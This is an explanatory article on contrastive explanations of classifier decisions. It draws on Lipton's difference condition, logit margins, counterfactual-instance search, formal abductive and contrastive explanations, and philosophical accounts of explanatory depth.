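# Contrastive explanations of classifier decisions and the role of model internals

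## What does it mean to ask why a classifier chose one class rather than another?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to a species of bird, a loan application to "approve" or "decline", or a short biography to an occupation. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rules they apply. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this class rather than that one?". The class the model chose is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil.

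People seem to ask for contrastive explanations by default. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, draws on an earlier survey of more than 250 works in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He says perhaps its most important finding is that people ask "why P rather than Q?" instead of "why P?", though they often leave Q unspoken. They tend to ask when something has surprised them, and Q, the foil, is what they had expected. Engineers have other reasons to ask, and Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, mention misclassified inputs, pairs of classes that a model tends to confuse, and decisions where two classes were almost tied. In all these cases, the engineer wants to know what separated two particular classes, which a list of everything that favoured the winner can easily miss.

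Researchers disagree about what an answer must contain and whether giving one requires looking inside the network. Following this disagreement requires a rough knowledge of the network's internals.

### The parts of a classifier

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The network's input is also a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or an applicant's income and age. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a "feature" as an input variable, but the longer name "input feature" avoids confusion later. The hidden layers lie between the input and the output. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input.

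A neural classifier can be divided into an encoder, which turns the input into activations, and a head, which turns those activations into one score per class. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026), which treats malware classification as an image problem, is a typical example. Its encoder is ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and produces 512 activations, F(x), for an input x. Its head has 512 weights and one constant, called a bias, for each class. The head computes W·F(x) + b, which means that for each class it multiplies every activation by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and adds the bias. These raw scores are called logits, and the model chooses the class with the highest logit.

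A last step, the softmax function, turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. When one probability is divided by another the total cancels, which leaves

p(fact) / p(foil) = exp(logit of fact − logit of foil).

How far the model ranks the fact above the foil depends only on the logit margin, which is the fact's logit minus the foil's. Raising both logits by the same amount doesn't change the margin, and neither does changing the logit of a third class. Visser and colleagues explain the margin by dividing it among concepts that they extract from inside an image classifier.

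Researchers can choose where to cut the model. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, cut it just before the final layer, so the head is linear. Each logit is then the sum of a separate contribution from each activation, plus a bias. An earlier cut leaves nonlinear layers in the head, where the effect of one activation can depend on the values of the others, so there is no longer one obvious way to divide a logit among the activations.

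Between input and output, a network computes many properties of the input that no programmer specified. These properties are called intermediate features. One might be a quantity in the activations that rises when the picture contains a curved edge, or a light area next to a dark one. A concept is a property that people can recognise and name, such as "white wing patch". An intermediate feature may match a concept, partly overlap with one, or match nothing that people have a word for.

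Researchers use the word "feature" inconsistently. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), those who study network internals use it for single neurons, for directions in activation space and for the components of circuits (a circuit is a part of the network said to produce a given behaviour). These have in common only that they are internal units on which one can intervene. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, applies the word to any representation in the model that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. This definition assumes that a feature matches a concept, which is usually what one would like to find out. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace the confusion to an ambiguity familiar to philosophers of mind. "Feature" sometimes means the vehicle, such as a neuron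 or a direction inside the model, and sometimes the content, such as the curve or the Golden Gate Bridge in a picture. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that people may attach a description to an internal feature even though the feature corresponds to no concept they use in their own reasoning and the description misses what the feature does in the computation.

### Fact, foil and the difference condition

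The theory of contrastive questions predates the current interest in neural networks, and much of what computer scientists use comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton borrows the example of a famine in India. A farmer explains it by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store enough food. Both can be right because they have different foils, or alternatives, in mind. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the shortage of stored food explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

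Lipton first stated the rule behind such cases, called the difference condition, in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, provided Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, it was still a cause of Smith's illness, but it does not explain the contrast. Lipton notes the similarity to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

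On one rival account, which Lipton associates with Dennis Temple, answering "why P rather than Q?" only requires explaining P and noting that P ruled Q out. Lipton objects that any explanation of P would then work equally well for every foil that P excludes, which is false. An explanation of why Johnson rather than Christie won a race may not explain why Johnson rather than Williams won it. The objection also applies to classifiers, since choosing one class excludes all the others. An explanation method follows Temple's account if it lists the same reasons for the chosen class regardless of the foil.

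David Lewis proposed an account closer to Lipton's own, in which we explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. The two accounts agree on this case, but they would differ if Oxford had invited him as well. Monash's invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it could hardly have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would not explain his choice. It would fail Lipton's difference condition, because Oxford's invitation is the corresponding event.

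Miller applies the condition to classifiers with an example about two birds. A model correctly labels a picture of a crow. If someone asks why it is a crow, a good answer points to the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. If someone asks why it is a crow instead of a magpie, most of that answer is useless, because the questioner can already see that the animal is a bird, and magpies also have beaks, feathers, wings and feet. A good answer now points to a difference, such as the white in a magpie's plumage. The explainer can leave out the causes that the two classes share, so the answer is shorter and requires knowing only the causes that bear on this contrast, not every cause of the decision.

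Changing the foil changes which causes the explanation leaves out. Jacovi and colleagues use the biography of a dentist, which mentions 25 years of experience, an affiliation with a medical centre and a specialty in oral and maxillofacial surgery. The affiliation is evidence for "dentist" over "accountant", but hardly any evidence for "dentist" over "surgeon".

A contrastive answer can still include shared properties. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) formalize contrastive questions in logic and require an answer with three parts: a statement specific to the fact, a parallel statement specific to the foil, and a common context that holds for both. They keep the answer as short as possible and, where there is a choice, move material into the context. If the question is why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" is not a difference, but it may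 belong in the context because it separates both cats and dogs from crows.

Lipton admitted that the difference condition was unfinished. It does not specify what makes an event in one history "correspond" to an event in another, or how to handle several differences that favor opposite outcomes. It also works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, as with Smith and Jones. Some questions about classifiers do involve two cases, such as why the model labeled one picture a crow and another a magpie. Miller calls these questions bi-factual. More often, the question concerns a single picture and a class that the model did not choose, so there is no second case. A classifier with a linear head provides a substitute, because it computes logits for both the fact and the foil from the same activations. If feathers raised the magpie logit, the corresponding event is their effect on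 the crow logit, and anyone with access to the head can read off both amounts and subtract. Differences that favor opposite outcomes have opposite signs.

### Counterfactual instances

A contrastive question is easy to confuse with one kind of answer to it, the counterfactual instance, which is a changed version of the input that receives a different class. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) gives the example of Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000 and whose bank has turned down his loan application. The bank's model would have approved the loan if he had earned $35,000 and everything else had been the same. The application with the higher income is a counterfactual instance.

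A counterfactual instance is an input, and it doesn't have to supply the same things as a contrastive explanation. White and d'Avila Garcez describe the usual search as one for the smallest change that alters the class. The new class must be the foil if there are only two classes, but with a thousand it could be any of the others unless the search also fixes the target. The altered input also doesn't show what the fact and the foil have in common. White and d'Avila Garcez argue that it explains little without a general relation from which one can work out how the outcome would vary with its causes, which the philosopher James Woodward requires of an explanation.

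*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) warns that "counterfactual" and "contrastive" are not synonyms, although authors often use them interchangeably. Miller observes that most methods for answering "why not?" questions are counterfactual, because they do not explicitly use the difference between fact and foil. *ReasonX* (2026) uses "contrastive explanation" for what White and d'Avila Garcez call a counterfactual instance, to avoid confusion with counterfactuals in statistics. Logicians define a formal contrastive explanation, or CXp, as a minimal set of features that can alter the prediction if they are allowed to change.

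### A worked example

For example, a very small classifier might have a linear head, no biases and three activations, which stand for feathers, a beak and a white patch. All three features are present in a picture, so each activation is 1. The model labels the picture a magpie, which makes "magpie" the fact and "crow" the foil, the reverse of their roles in Miller's picture.

| Feature | Contribution to "magpie" | Contribution to "crow" | Difference |
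|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Beak | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| White patch | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Logit | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The question "why magpie?" has three equally weighted answers, the feathers, the beak and the white patch, because each adds 2 to the magpie logit. Only the white patch answers "why magpie rather than crow?" The feathers and beak help cause the high magpie score, but each has an exact counterpart among the causes of the crow score, so the difference condition excludes them. The white patch accounts for the whole margin of 3, because it adds 2 to the magpie logit and subtracts 1 from the crow logit. That margin makes "magpie" about twenty times as probable as "crow".

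Intervening on the features confirms the subtraction. To intervene on a variable is to set it to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and see how the outcome changes while the outcome's other causes stay the same. Setting feathers to zero lowers the logits to 4 and 1, so the margin is still 3. Setting the white patch to zero gives 4 and 4, so the margin falls to 0. The magpie logit drops by 2 in both cases, so looking at it alone would suggest that the two features matter equally.

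Suppose the model also has a class "cat", with weights of −2 for feathers, −2 for a beak and 2 for a white patch. The cat logit for the same picture is −2, so the margin of "magpie" over "cat" is 8. Feathers and the beak contribute 4 each. The white patch, which accounted for the whole margin in the previous comparison, contributes nothing here, because many cats have one too and its weight is 2 for both classes.

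The three activations in the table were easy to interpret because they were already named, but activations in a real classifier are not. Subtracting the crow weights from the magpie weights is just as easy in a head with 512 activations, but it produces 512 unlabeled differences, and any given one may have no label to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The activation with the largest difference might rise for both white patches and snow, while the white patch itself might be represented weakly across forty other activations. A list of numbered activations and their contributions would correctly account for the margin, but it would not help Miller's questioner, who wanted to know about the bird.

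Must the features in a contrastive explanation have names, or is it enough to show the difference in some other way? If they must have names, does someone have to find the features inside the model, or can a person bring a list of concepts from outside and test the model against it? And what happens to the explanation when the features are hard to name, or when the person who has to explain the decision cannot access them?

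## How much can be explained from inputs and outputs alone?

Many researchers explain a classifier without naming anything inside it. They change the input, watch the output, and report which changes made a difference. Mr Jones's refused loan is a convenient case, because the arithmetic is short. Suppose his bank computes

score = 0.1 × income − 0.05 × debt − 3,

with both amounts in thousands of dollars, and approves every application that scores 0 or more. Mr Jones earns 32 and owes 10, so his score is 3.2 − 0.5 − 3 = −0.3 and the bank refuses. An income of 35 would bring the score to exactly 0, and so would a debt of 4. Either change reverses the refusal, and Mr Jones can aim for one of them without knowing that a formula exists.

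Neither answer gives the rule. An income of 35 is enough only for someone who owes 10 or less, and an applicant who earns 35 and owes 20 scores −0.5. Two points fix a line, so someone who had both answers and knew that the boundary between refusal and approval was straight could work out that the bank approves when income is at least 30 plus half the debt. But the two answers don't show that the boundary is straight. A neural network's boundary bends, and two points on it reveal little about where the rest of it runs.

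### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave this kind of search its standard form. They were responding to a debate over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In their view, a refused applicant wants to understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. None of these aims requires the model's internal logic, which lenders may want to keep secret anyway. Their method looks for an input x′ that solves

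min over x′, max over λ:  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, f is the model, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures the distance between two inputs. The squared term is large when the model's output for x′ is far from y′, and the distance term is large when x′ is far from x. In practice the program solves for x′, raises the weight λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

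Wachter and colleagues ran the search with Adam, an algorithm that normally trains a network by adjusting its weights. They kept the weights fixed and used Adam to adjust the input instead. Adam relies on gradients, which here measure how fast the output changes with each input value. Running the search therefore usually requires more access than submitting inputs and reading outputs, though the applicant who receives the answer needs no access to the model.

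The recommended change depends heavily on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a typical distance from the median in the data, and adding up the results. If the typical deviation is 10 for incomes and 3 for debts, Mr Jones's extra 3 of income gives a distance of 0.3 and his debt reduction of 6 gives 2, so the search recommends a higher income. If the typical deviations are 5 and 20, the distances are 0.6 and 0.3, and the search recommends paying off debt, although the applicant and the bank's rule are the same. Unscaled squared distances would give a third answer, an income of 34.4 and a debt of 8.8, because squaring penalises one large change more than small changes spread over all the features. Wachter and colleagues prefer absolute distances because these tend to leave most features unchanged,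 which makes the answer easier to communicate.

Wachter and colleagues' own experiment shows that a poor choice of distance measure can produce impossible values. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, and asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black. With plain squared distances, the search assigned students races of 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search gave one student a grade-point average of −1.6 and another 8.4. Scaling each feature by its spread brought the grade-point averages back to normal values.

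The search also produced evidence that the model's predictions depended on race, since the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many changes that would produce a different output.

### Missing symptoms and edited sentences

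A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu and not pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever fit both illnesses, so the diagnosis depends on the missing symptoms. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explains the outputs of neural networks in the same way, by what is present and what is absent. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself for the model to output the same class. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the class, so it must be absent. In one example, a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3. The pertinent positive is a set of pixels that still looks like a 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would make the network classify the digit as a 5.

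The contrasting class, 5, came from the search rather than from the question. To find a pertinent negative, Dhurandhar and colleagues minimise the original class's score minus the highest score among all the other classes, so any class that overtakes the original can serve as the contrast. They also have to define what it means for a feature to be absent. For white digits on a black background, an absent pixel is a black one, and for colour photographs they suggest treating the most common or the median pixel value as blank. A loan application has no such natural blank, since an income of 0 is itself a meaningful value.

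*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) presents a method that lets the questioner name the foil. MiCE edits a text until the classifier outputs the foil, changing as few words as it can. Ross and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question of where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, to which the answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" changes the answer to the foil "on the bed", and replacing "clean" with "dirty" changes it to the foil "in the laundry hamper".

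MiCE first trains an editor, a language model that fills gaps in a text. The program removes the words to which the classifier's output is most sensitive, as measured by gradients, and the editor learns to restore them from the remaining text and the class label. To explain a decision, the program then removes words from the text, gives the editor the foil as the label, and runs the classifier on the edited texts. A binary search keeps the share of removed words low. On film reviews, with the classifier's second choice as the foil, the edits changed the classifier's output to the foil every time and altered 17% of the words on average. On multiple-choice reading questions, they succeeded in 91.5% of cases and altered 33% of the words.

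One of these edits changed the classifier's prediction from positive to negative by changing only the review's rating, from 7/10 to 4/10, although the rest of the text praised its subject. Ross and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied on ratings, so they collected 902 reviews for which a very small edit had been enough. They found that MiCE inserted and removed ratings more often than the frequency of ratings in the reviews would predict. They learned this general fact about the classifier by comparing inputs and outputs, but they needed hundreds of edits and a guess about what the edits had in common.

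A single edit is also only one of several that could reverse the decision. For 76 reviews, Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits that also reversed the classifier's decision. People changed 15% of the words and MiCE changed 18%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed.

### Guarantees over all inputs

Logicians ask for more than a nearby input that happens to work. They want a statement that holds for every possible input, and they have two main kinds. A formal abductive explanation, or AXp, is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction if they keep their values, whatever the other features do. The other kind is the formal contrastive explanation, or CXp, which can alter the prediction when only its own features change. Both are minimal, in that no feature can leave the set without spoiling it. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva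 (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, write the two conditions as follows, for an input v that the classifier κ puts in class c:

- A set X is sufficient if every input x that agrees with v on X has κ(x) = c.
- A set Y can alter the prediction if some input x that agrees with v outside Y has κ(x) ≠ c.

Mr Jones's refusal has two CXps, {income} and {debt}, since a change in either one can reverse it. Its only AXp is {income, debt}, because neither his income of 32 nor his debt of 10 guarantees refusal by itself. With the same income and a debt of 4, for example, he would have been approved. An applicant who earns 20 and owes 10 would score −1 even with no debt, so {income} is both her only AXp and her only CXp. The AXp shows that an income of 20 leads to refusal at any level of debt, which no single counterfactual could show.

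The AXps and CXps of a prediction determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Every AXp is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, and vice versa. For Mr Jones, {income, debt} is the smallest set that shares a member with both {income} and {debt}. An AXp must hit every CXp because, if it missed one, somebody could change the features in that CXp and alter the prediction without touching the AXp, which the AXp is supposed to rule out. Programs use this duality to find all the AXps from the CXps, or all the CXps from the AXps.

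A CXp lists the features to change but not their new values. Ignatiev and colleagues add the values in their conjunctive counterfactual explanation, or CFXp, which also lists a "support" of features that must keep their old values. The new prediction is then certain whatever values the other features take. For Mr Jones, one CFXp is "raise income to 35 and keep debt at 10". If debts at this bank never exceed 50, another is "raise income to 55", with nothing in the support, because 5.5 − 2.5 − 3 is still 0 when debt is 50. The second CFXp requires a larger change but covers a range of applicants, so it describes the rule more fully.

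Ignatiev and colleagues computed CFXps for 3,755 predictions on 21 tables of data, using both ensembles of decision trees and small neural networks. The neural networks had at most 60 inputs and two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 neurons. For these networks, a CFXp changed about 2 features on average, while the method of Wachter and colleagues changed about 20. The guarantee made the explanations much longer, however, because an applicant would also have to hold constant the features in the support, about 20 more on average.

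### Which other class?

Despite its name, a formal contrastive explanation does not specify a foil, the particular class the input could have received instead. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) says that such an explanation answers why the input did not receive a class other than c, the class it was assigned. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) remark that the definition treats all other results as equivalent, so a classifier with many classes is treated as if it had only two.

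This makes no difference to Mr Jones, whose bank can only approve or refuse. But suppose the bank sends every application with a score from −0.2 up to 0 to a loan officer. An applicant who earns 29 and owes 10 scores −0.6 and is refused. If she paid off the whole debt, she would score −0.1 and her application would go to the officer, so {debt} is a CXp. But no reduction in debt could get her approved, so if she asked "why refused rather than approved?", the correct answer would be her income, not her debt.

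The repair is to replace "some class other than c" with the foil. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) already called this possible and simple, and Ignatiev and colleagues define a targeted CFXp that guarantees a chosen class. But an answer to "what would have to change to get the foil?" can still differ from an answer to "why the fact rather than the foil?". Geibinger and colleagues, whose three-part answers name both classes, show this with a classifier that calls a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It calls a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird being classified is large and has a pouch, a white body and webbed feet. The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and shrink the bird. The shortest reasons, however, are that the bird is a pelican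 because it has a pouch, and that a seagull would be small, with no pouch and a grey wing. They mention the grey wing because it is shorter to state than a white body and webbed feet, even though this bird already has those two features.

*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies Lipton's difference condition to description logic, a family of formal languages for storing facts and definitions. In its example, a company hires Alice but not Bob. The company hires qualified AI experts, and a person can become an AI expert by either publishing on AI or working in it. Both candidates are qualified, but Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on pure mathematics. The answer to "Why Alice?" is that she is qualified and publishes on machine learning. "Why not Bob?" has several answers, including that he does not work in AI. Mahmood and colleagues object to answering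 the two questions separately, because Bob would have to compare the answers himself and they might have nothing in common. In this example, the only answer about Bob that corresponds to something in Alice's case is that he has not published on AI.

The logicians can match fact and foil neatly because their rules already contain the terms for the comparison, such as "beak pouch" and "publishes in". A loan table also has named columns. An image classifier receives only pixel values, with no such terms attached.

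### Why pixels are different

Image classifiers commonly take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1 and the margin between two classes is a weighted sum of them, as in the loan formula, but with weights that average only 0.001 in absolute value. If every number shifts by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the margin changes by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5, which is enough to overturn many decisions. Nobody would see the difference, because 0.01 is only about two and a half steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Shifting both income and debt by 0.01 in the same way changes the loan score by only 0.0015.

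Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Deep networks have the same weakness, although they are not weighted sums. One well-known attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class. In the paper that introduced their method, Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". Their objective does not exclude it, because the altered image gets the desired output and is very close to the original.

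The explanation is true, since the model really would have chosen the other class. But it is useless, because no one could state the difference except as a list of 150,528 small shifts.

Attempts to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples all rely on something besides the model's inputs and outputs. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) reports one proposal, which defines an adversarial example as a counterfactual that the model misclassifies. Applying this definition requires knowing the correct class. Altmeyer and colleagues themselves use the size of the change. Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world" as well as a close one. They thought that researchers would have to learn how to characterise the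 space of real images before they could rely on counterfactuals for images.

Formal guarantees run into the same difficulty with pixels. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) looked for a set of pixels that, if held fixed, would guarantee a network's classification of a handwritten digit even if every other pixel changed by up to 0.25. They judged the resulting set too large to be meaningful. It was large partly because the verifier, the program that checks each guarantee, often ran out of time, and the standard procedure then keeps the pixel being checked. When they highlighted only the pixels for which the verifier had found a change of class, a small group remained that suggested how one digit could turn into another. A person still had to recognise the stroke in the highlighted pixels.

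*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) finds its pixel sets by querying the model instead of using a verifier. In one photograph, it isolates the pixels that make a network output "ladybug", and without them the output becomes "leaf beetle". These pixels show where in the picture the difference between the two classes lies, but not whether the insect's spots, colour or shape mattered. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines abductive and contrastive explanations over concepts instead of pixels.

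### Making counterfactuals plausible

The obvious remedy for adversarial counterfactuals is to restrict the search to inputs that could really occur. For tables, people can write the restrictions down. *ReasonX*, for example, lets a user enter background knowledge as linear constraints, such as a requirement that an applicant's age does not fall. Nobody can write constraints that describe all realistic photographs, so researchers train a second model to recognise or produce them. Dhurandhar and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. After training on digits, it reconstructs digits well and other images badly, so they add the reconstruction error to the quantity that the search minimises. They left out the autoencoder for a table of company invoices, because every permitted combination of values made sense. In MiCE, the editor helps keep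 counterfactuals realistic by filling gaps with fluent text, and an image generator can do the same for photographs.

But if a second model makes the counterfactual look realistic, the realism may come entirely from that model. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that one can find plausible counterfactuals even for a classifier that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. The restricted search then shows a convincing change that would alter the decision, although an invisible change would also alter it. They propose instead to train the classifier so that an ordinary search finds plausible counterfactuals.

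During training, their program repeatedly takes an example, picks another class at random as the target, and searches for a counterfactual in that class. It then adjusts the network to raise the target logit of a real member of the class and lower that of the counterfactual. Counterfactuals that look nothing like the real members therefore stop being classified as the target, and later searches have to move closer to the real members. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two adjustments increasingly cancel out. The program also saves inputs from the early steps of each search, when no feature has changed much, and trains the network to keep giving them their original class. These inputs serve as adversarial examples and take almost no extra computation to produce.

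Altmeyer and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets. They measured implausibility as the average distance between a counterfactual and real examples of the target class. They also measured how often the search reached the target class, and how far a counterfactual had to move from the original input when some features, such as age, could not change. The table shows five of the datasets.

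| Dataset | Change in implausibility | Change in distance with fixed features | Searches that reached the target, ordinary → new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (artificial) | −59% | −43% | 51% → 100% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100% → 72% |
| Census income | no clear change | no clear change | 99% → 68% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100% → 100% |

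The networks also became much more robust to adversarial attacks, mostly with little loss of accuracy on unaltered data. The gain in plausibility was largest on an artificial problem with two input features and small on the digits, the only images in the study. On a second measure of implausibility, the result for digits was too noisy to interpret. The sample counterfactuals looked more like recognisable digits after the new training, but these images have only 784 pixels, about a two-hundredth of the number of values in the photograph above. According to Altmeyer and colleagues, the distances for digits were longer because the new training removed adversarial counterfactuals that the ordinary network had nearby.

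Counterfactual training produces a different model, so it is of limited use for explaining a decision that an existing model has already made. When it succeeds with images, the answer to "why a 3 rather than a 5?" is a picture of a more convincing 5. The reader has to work out what changed between the two pictures and find a word for it, whereas Mr Jones can read the column heading to see what changed in his application.

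## Does an explanation need concepts, or is a counterfactual enough?

Mr Jones knows that an income of $35,000 would have got him the loan, but he doesn't know the bank's rule. Philosophers of science disagree about whether he has an explanation. Some think the counterfactual is enough. Others think a refused application and an approved one explain very little without a generalisation that connects them. A generalisation has to be about something, such as pixels, patches of yellow or shovels, so this second view soon leads to concepts.

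### Woodward's conditions

The argument starts from James Woodward's 2003 account of causal explanation. On an earlier account, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws. White and d'Avila Garcez repeat a well-known counterexample to that earlier account. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, so from this law one can deduce that a particular man who takes them will not become pregnant. The deduction is valid and its premises are true, but the pills don't explain why he doesn't become pregnant, because he wouldn't without them either.

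Woodward therefore asks what would happen under an intervention. To explain why a variable Y has the value y, one gives a generalisation G, which links changes in another variable X to changes in Y, and adds that X has the value x. This is at least a minimal explanation if it meets three conditions:

- The generalisation and the statements about X and Y are true, or approximately true.
- According to G, Y has the value y when an intervention sets X to x.
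- Some intervention that changes X to another value x′ would change Y to another value y′, and G gives y′ correctly.

The law about pills fails the third condition because nothing changes if the man stops taking them. The bank's scoring formula passes. Y is the decision, X is the pair of income and debt, and the formula correctly predicts that the refusal would become an approval if income rose to 35.

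Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, adopts Woodward's account for classifiers and points out that the causes in an explanation of a classifier are its inputs, even where cause and effect run the other way in the world. For example, the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, not the reverse. But if a program calculates heights from shadows, the length of the shadow explains the program's answer.

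The third condition also excludes rules that cover only one outcome. Two computer scientists, Fong and Vedaldi, define an explanation as a rule that predicts a classifier's response. One of their examples is the rule that a classifier outputs "robin" for exactly the images in the set of robin images. Buijsman compares this to answering a child who asks "why is that a robin?" with a long list of robin sightings. A better answer mentions the distinctive red breast, which implies that a bird without one would get another name.

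### The baseball and the window

Buijsman compares two explanations of why a window broke when someone threw a baseball at it. The shorter one is that the window would have stayed intact if the ball had been slower. The longer one adds that glass breaks when objects hit it above a certain speed, and that this ball exceeded that speed. The longer explanation is clearly better. Buijsman also claims, more controversially, that the shorter one explains the break only because the listener can guess the generalisation stated in the longer one.

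A third answer, that the window would not have broken if the Earth had had a certain larger mass, supports this claim. This counterfactual is also true, because with enough gravity the ball would have hit the ground before reaching the glass. But a listener who doesn't think of gravity learns almost nothing from it about why the window broke. The first and third answers have the same form, so the difference between them must come from what the listener can add to them.

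The case isn't quite decisive, because a much heavier Earth is a remote possibility and methods for finding counterfactuals look for nearby ones. A defender could say that the method would never produce this answer. Buijsman replies with a nearby example. A classifier outputs "banana" for a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel, but its output is correct when the shovel is red or blue and the rest of the picture is the same. Unlike the change in an adversarial example, this change is visible and easy to describe, yet its effect is still puzzling until one suspects that the classifier outputs "banana" for pictures with a lot of yellow.

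With loans, the listener can guess a generalisation easily and may guess wrong. At least three rules fit the fact that the bank refuses Mr Jones at an income of 32 and would approve him at 35:

- The bank weighs income against debt, as in the formula above, so he could also succeed by reducing his debt to 4.
- The bank ignores debt and approves everyone who earns 35 or more, so reducing his debt would be useless.
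- The bank would accept an income of 34 if he also enrolled on an MBA, a possibility that White and d'Avila Garcez raise.

White and d'Avila Garcez conclude that a counterfactual instance leaves out how much each cause matters, the shape of its effect and how the causes interact. Some methods that produce rules have a similar gap. Buijsman describes the output of LORE, a program that gives a rule for the actual decision and separate rules for other decisions. In one example, a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car is refused but would be approved with an income above 900, and neither rule covers an income of 850.

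Woodward's conditions are easier to meet than this argument suggests. "At a debt of 10, this bank refuses at an income of 32 and approves at 35" is a generalisation, though a very narrow one. It is true, covers the actual case, and gives the right result for one intervention. Buijsman concedes that the minimal case is "very minimal", because it needs only one alternative with a different outcome. So a counterfactual instance, with a brief statement of what stays constant, arguably meets the conditions as stated. White and d'Avila Garcez themselves call such instances shallow explanations at best, which is easier to defend than the claim that they explain nothing.

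The better objection is that the tiny generalisation lacks depth, which Buijsman measures by how many "what if things had been different?" questions an explanation can answer. The generalisation answers only one, while the bank's formula answers all of them.

White and d'Avila Garcez's method, CLEAR, is meant to provide depth without examining the model's internals. It generates many altered versions of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits an equation to the results. In their example, a neural network gives a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. CLEAR finds that the probability would be 0.57 if the person were married. Its equation predicts 0.61, and it reports the difference of 0.04 so the user can judge how much to trust the equation elsewhere.

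But a generalisation that lets us answer every question may still be useless. A complete list of a classifier's possible inputs and their outputs would let us answer every what-if question about it, but nobody could learn anything from reading the list. According to Buijsman, this is because the list's variables, such as the brightness of single pixels, aren't abstract enough.

### The pigeon that pecks at red

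The standard example in this debate is Sophie, a pigeon that the philosopher Stephen Yablo invented in 1992. Sophie has learned to peck at all red patches and at nothing else. An experimenter shows her a scarlet patch and she pecks. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, compares three explanations: that the patch was scarlet, that it was red, and that it was coloured. All three are true, but most people prefer "red". "Scarlet" wrongly suggests that Sophie would not have pecked at a crimson patch, and "coloured" wrongly suggests that she would have pecked at a blue one.

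The foil can change this preference. Suppose the laboratory has only scarlet patches and transparent ones. Then nobody can be misled about crimson or blue, and McDonnell observes that "scarlet" and "coloured" become acceptable too, although nothing about Sophie or the patch has changed. So the right level of description depends partly on which alternatives are possible.

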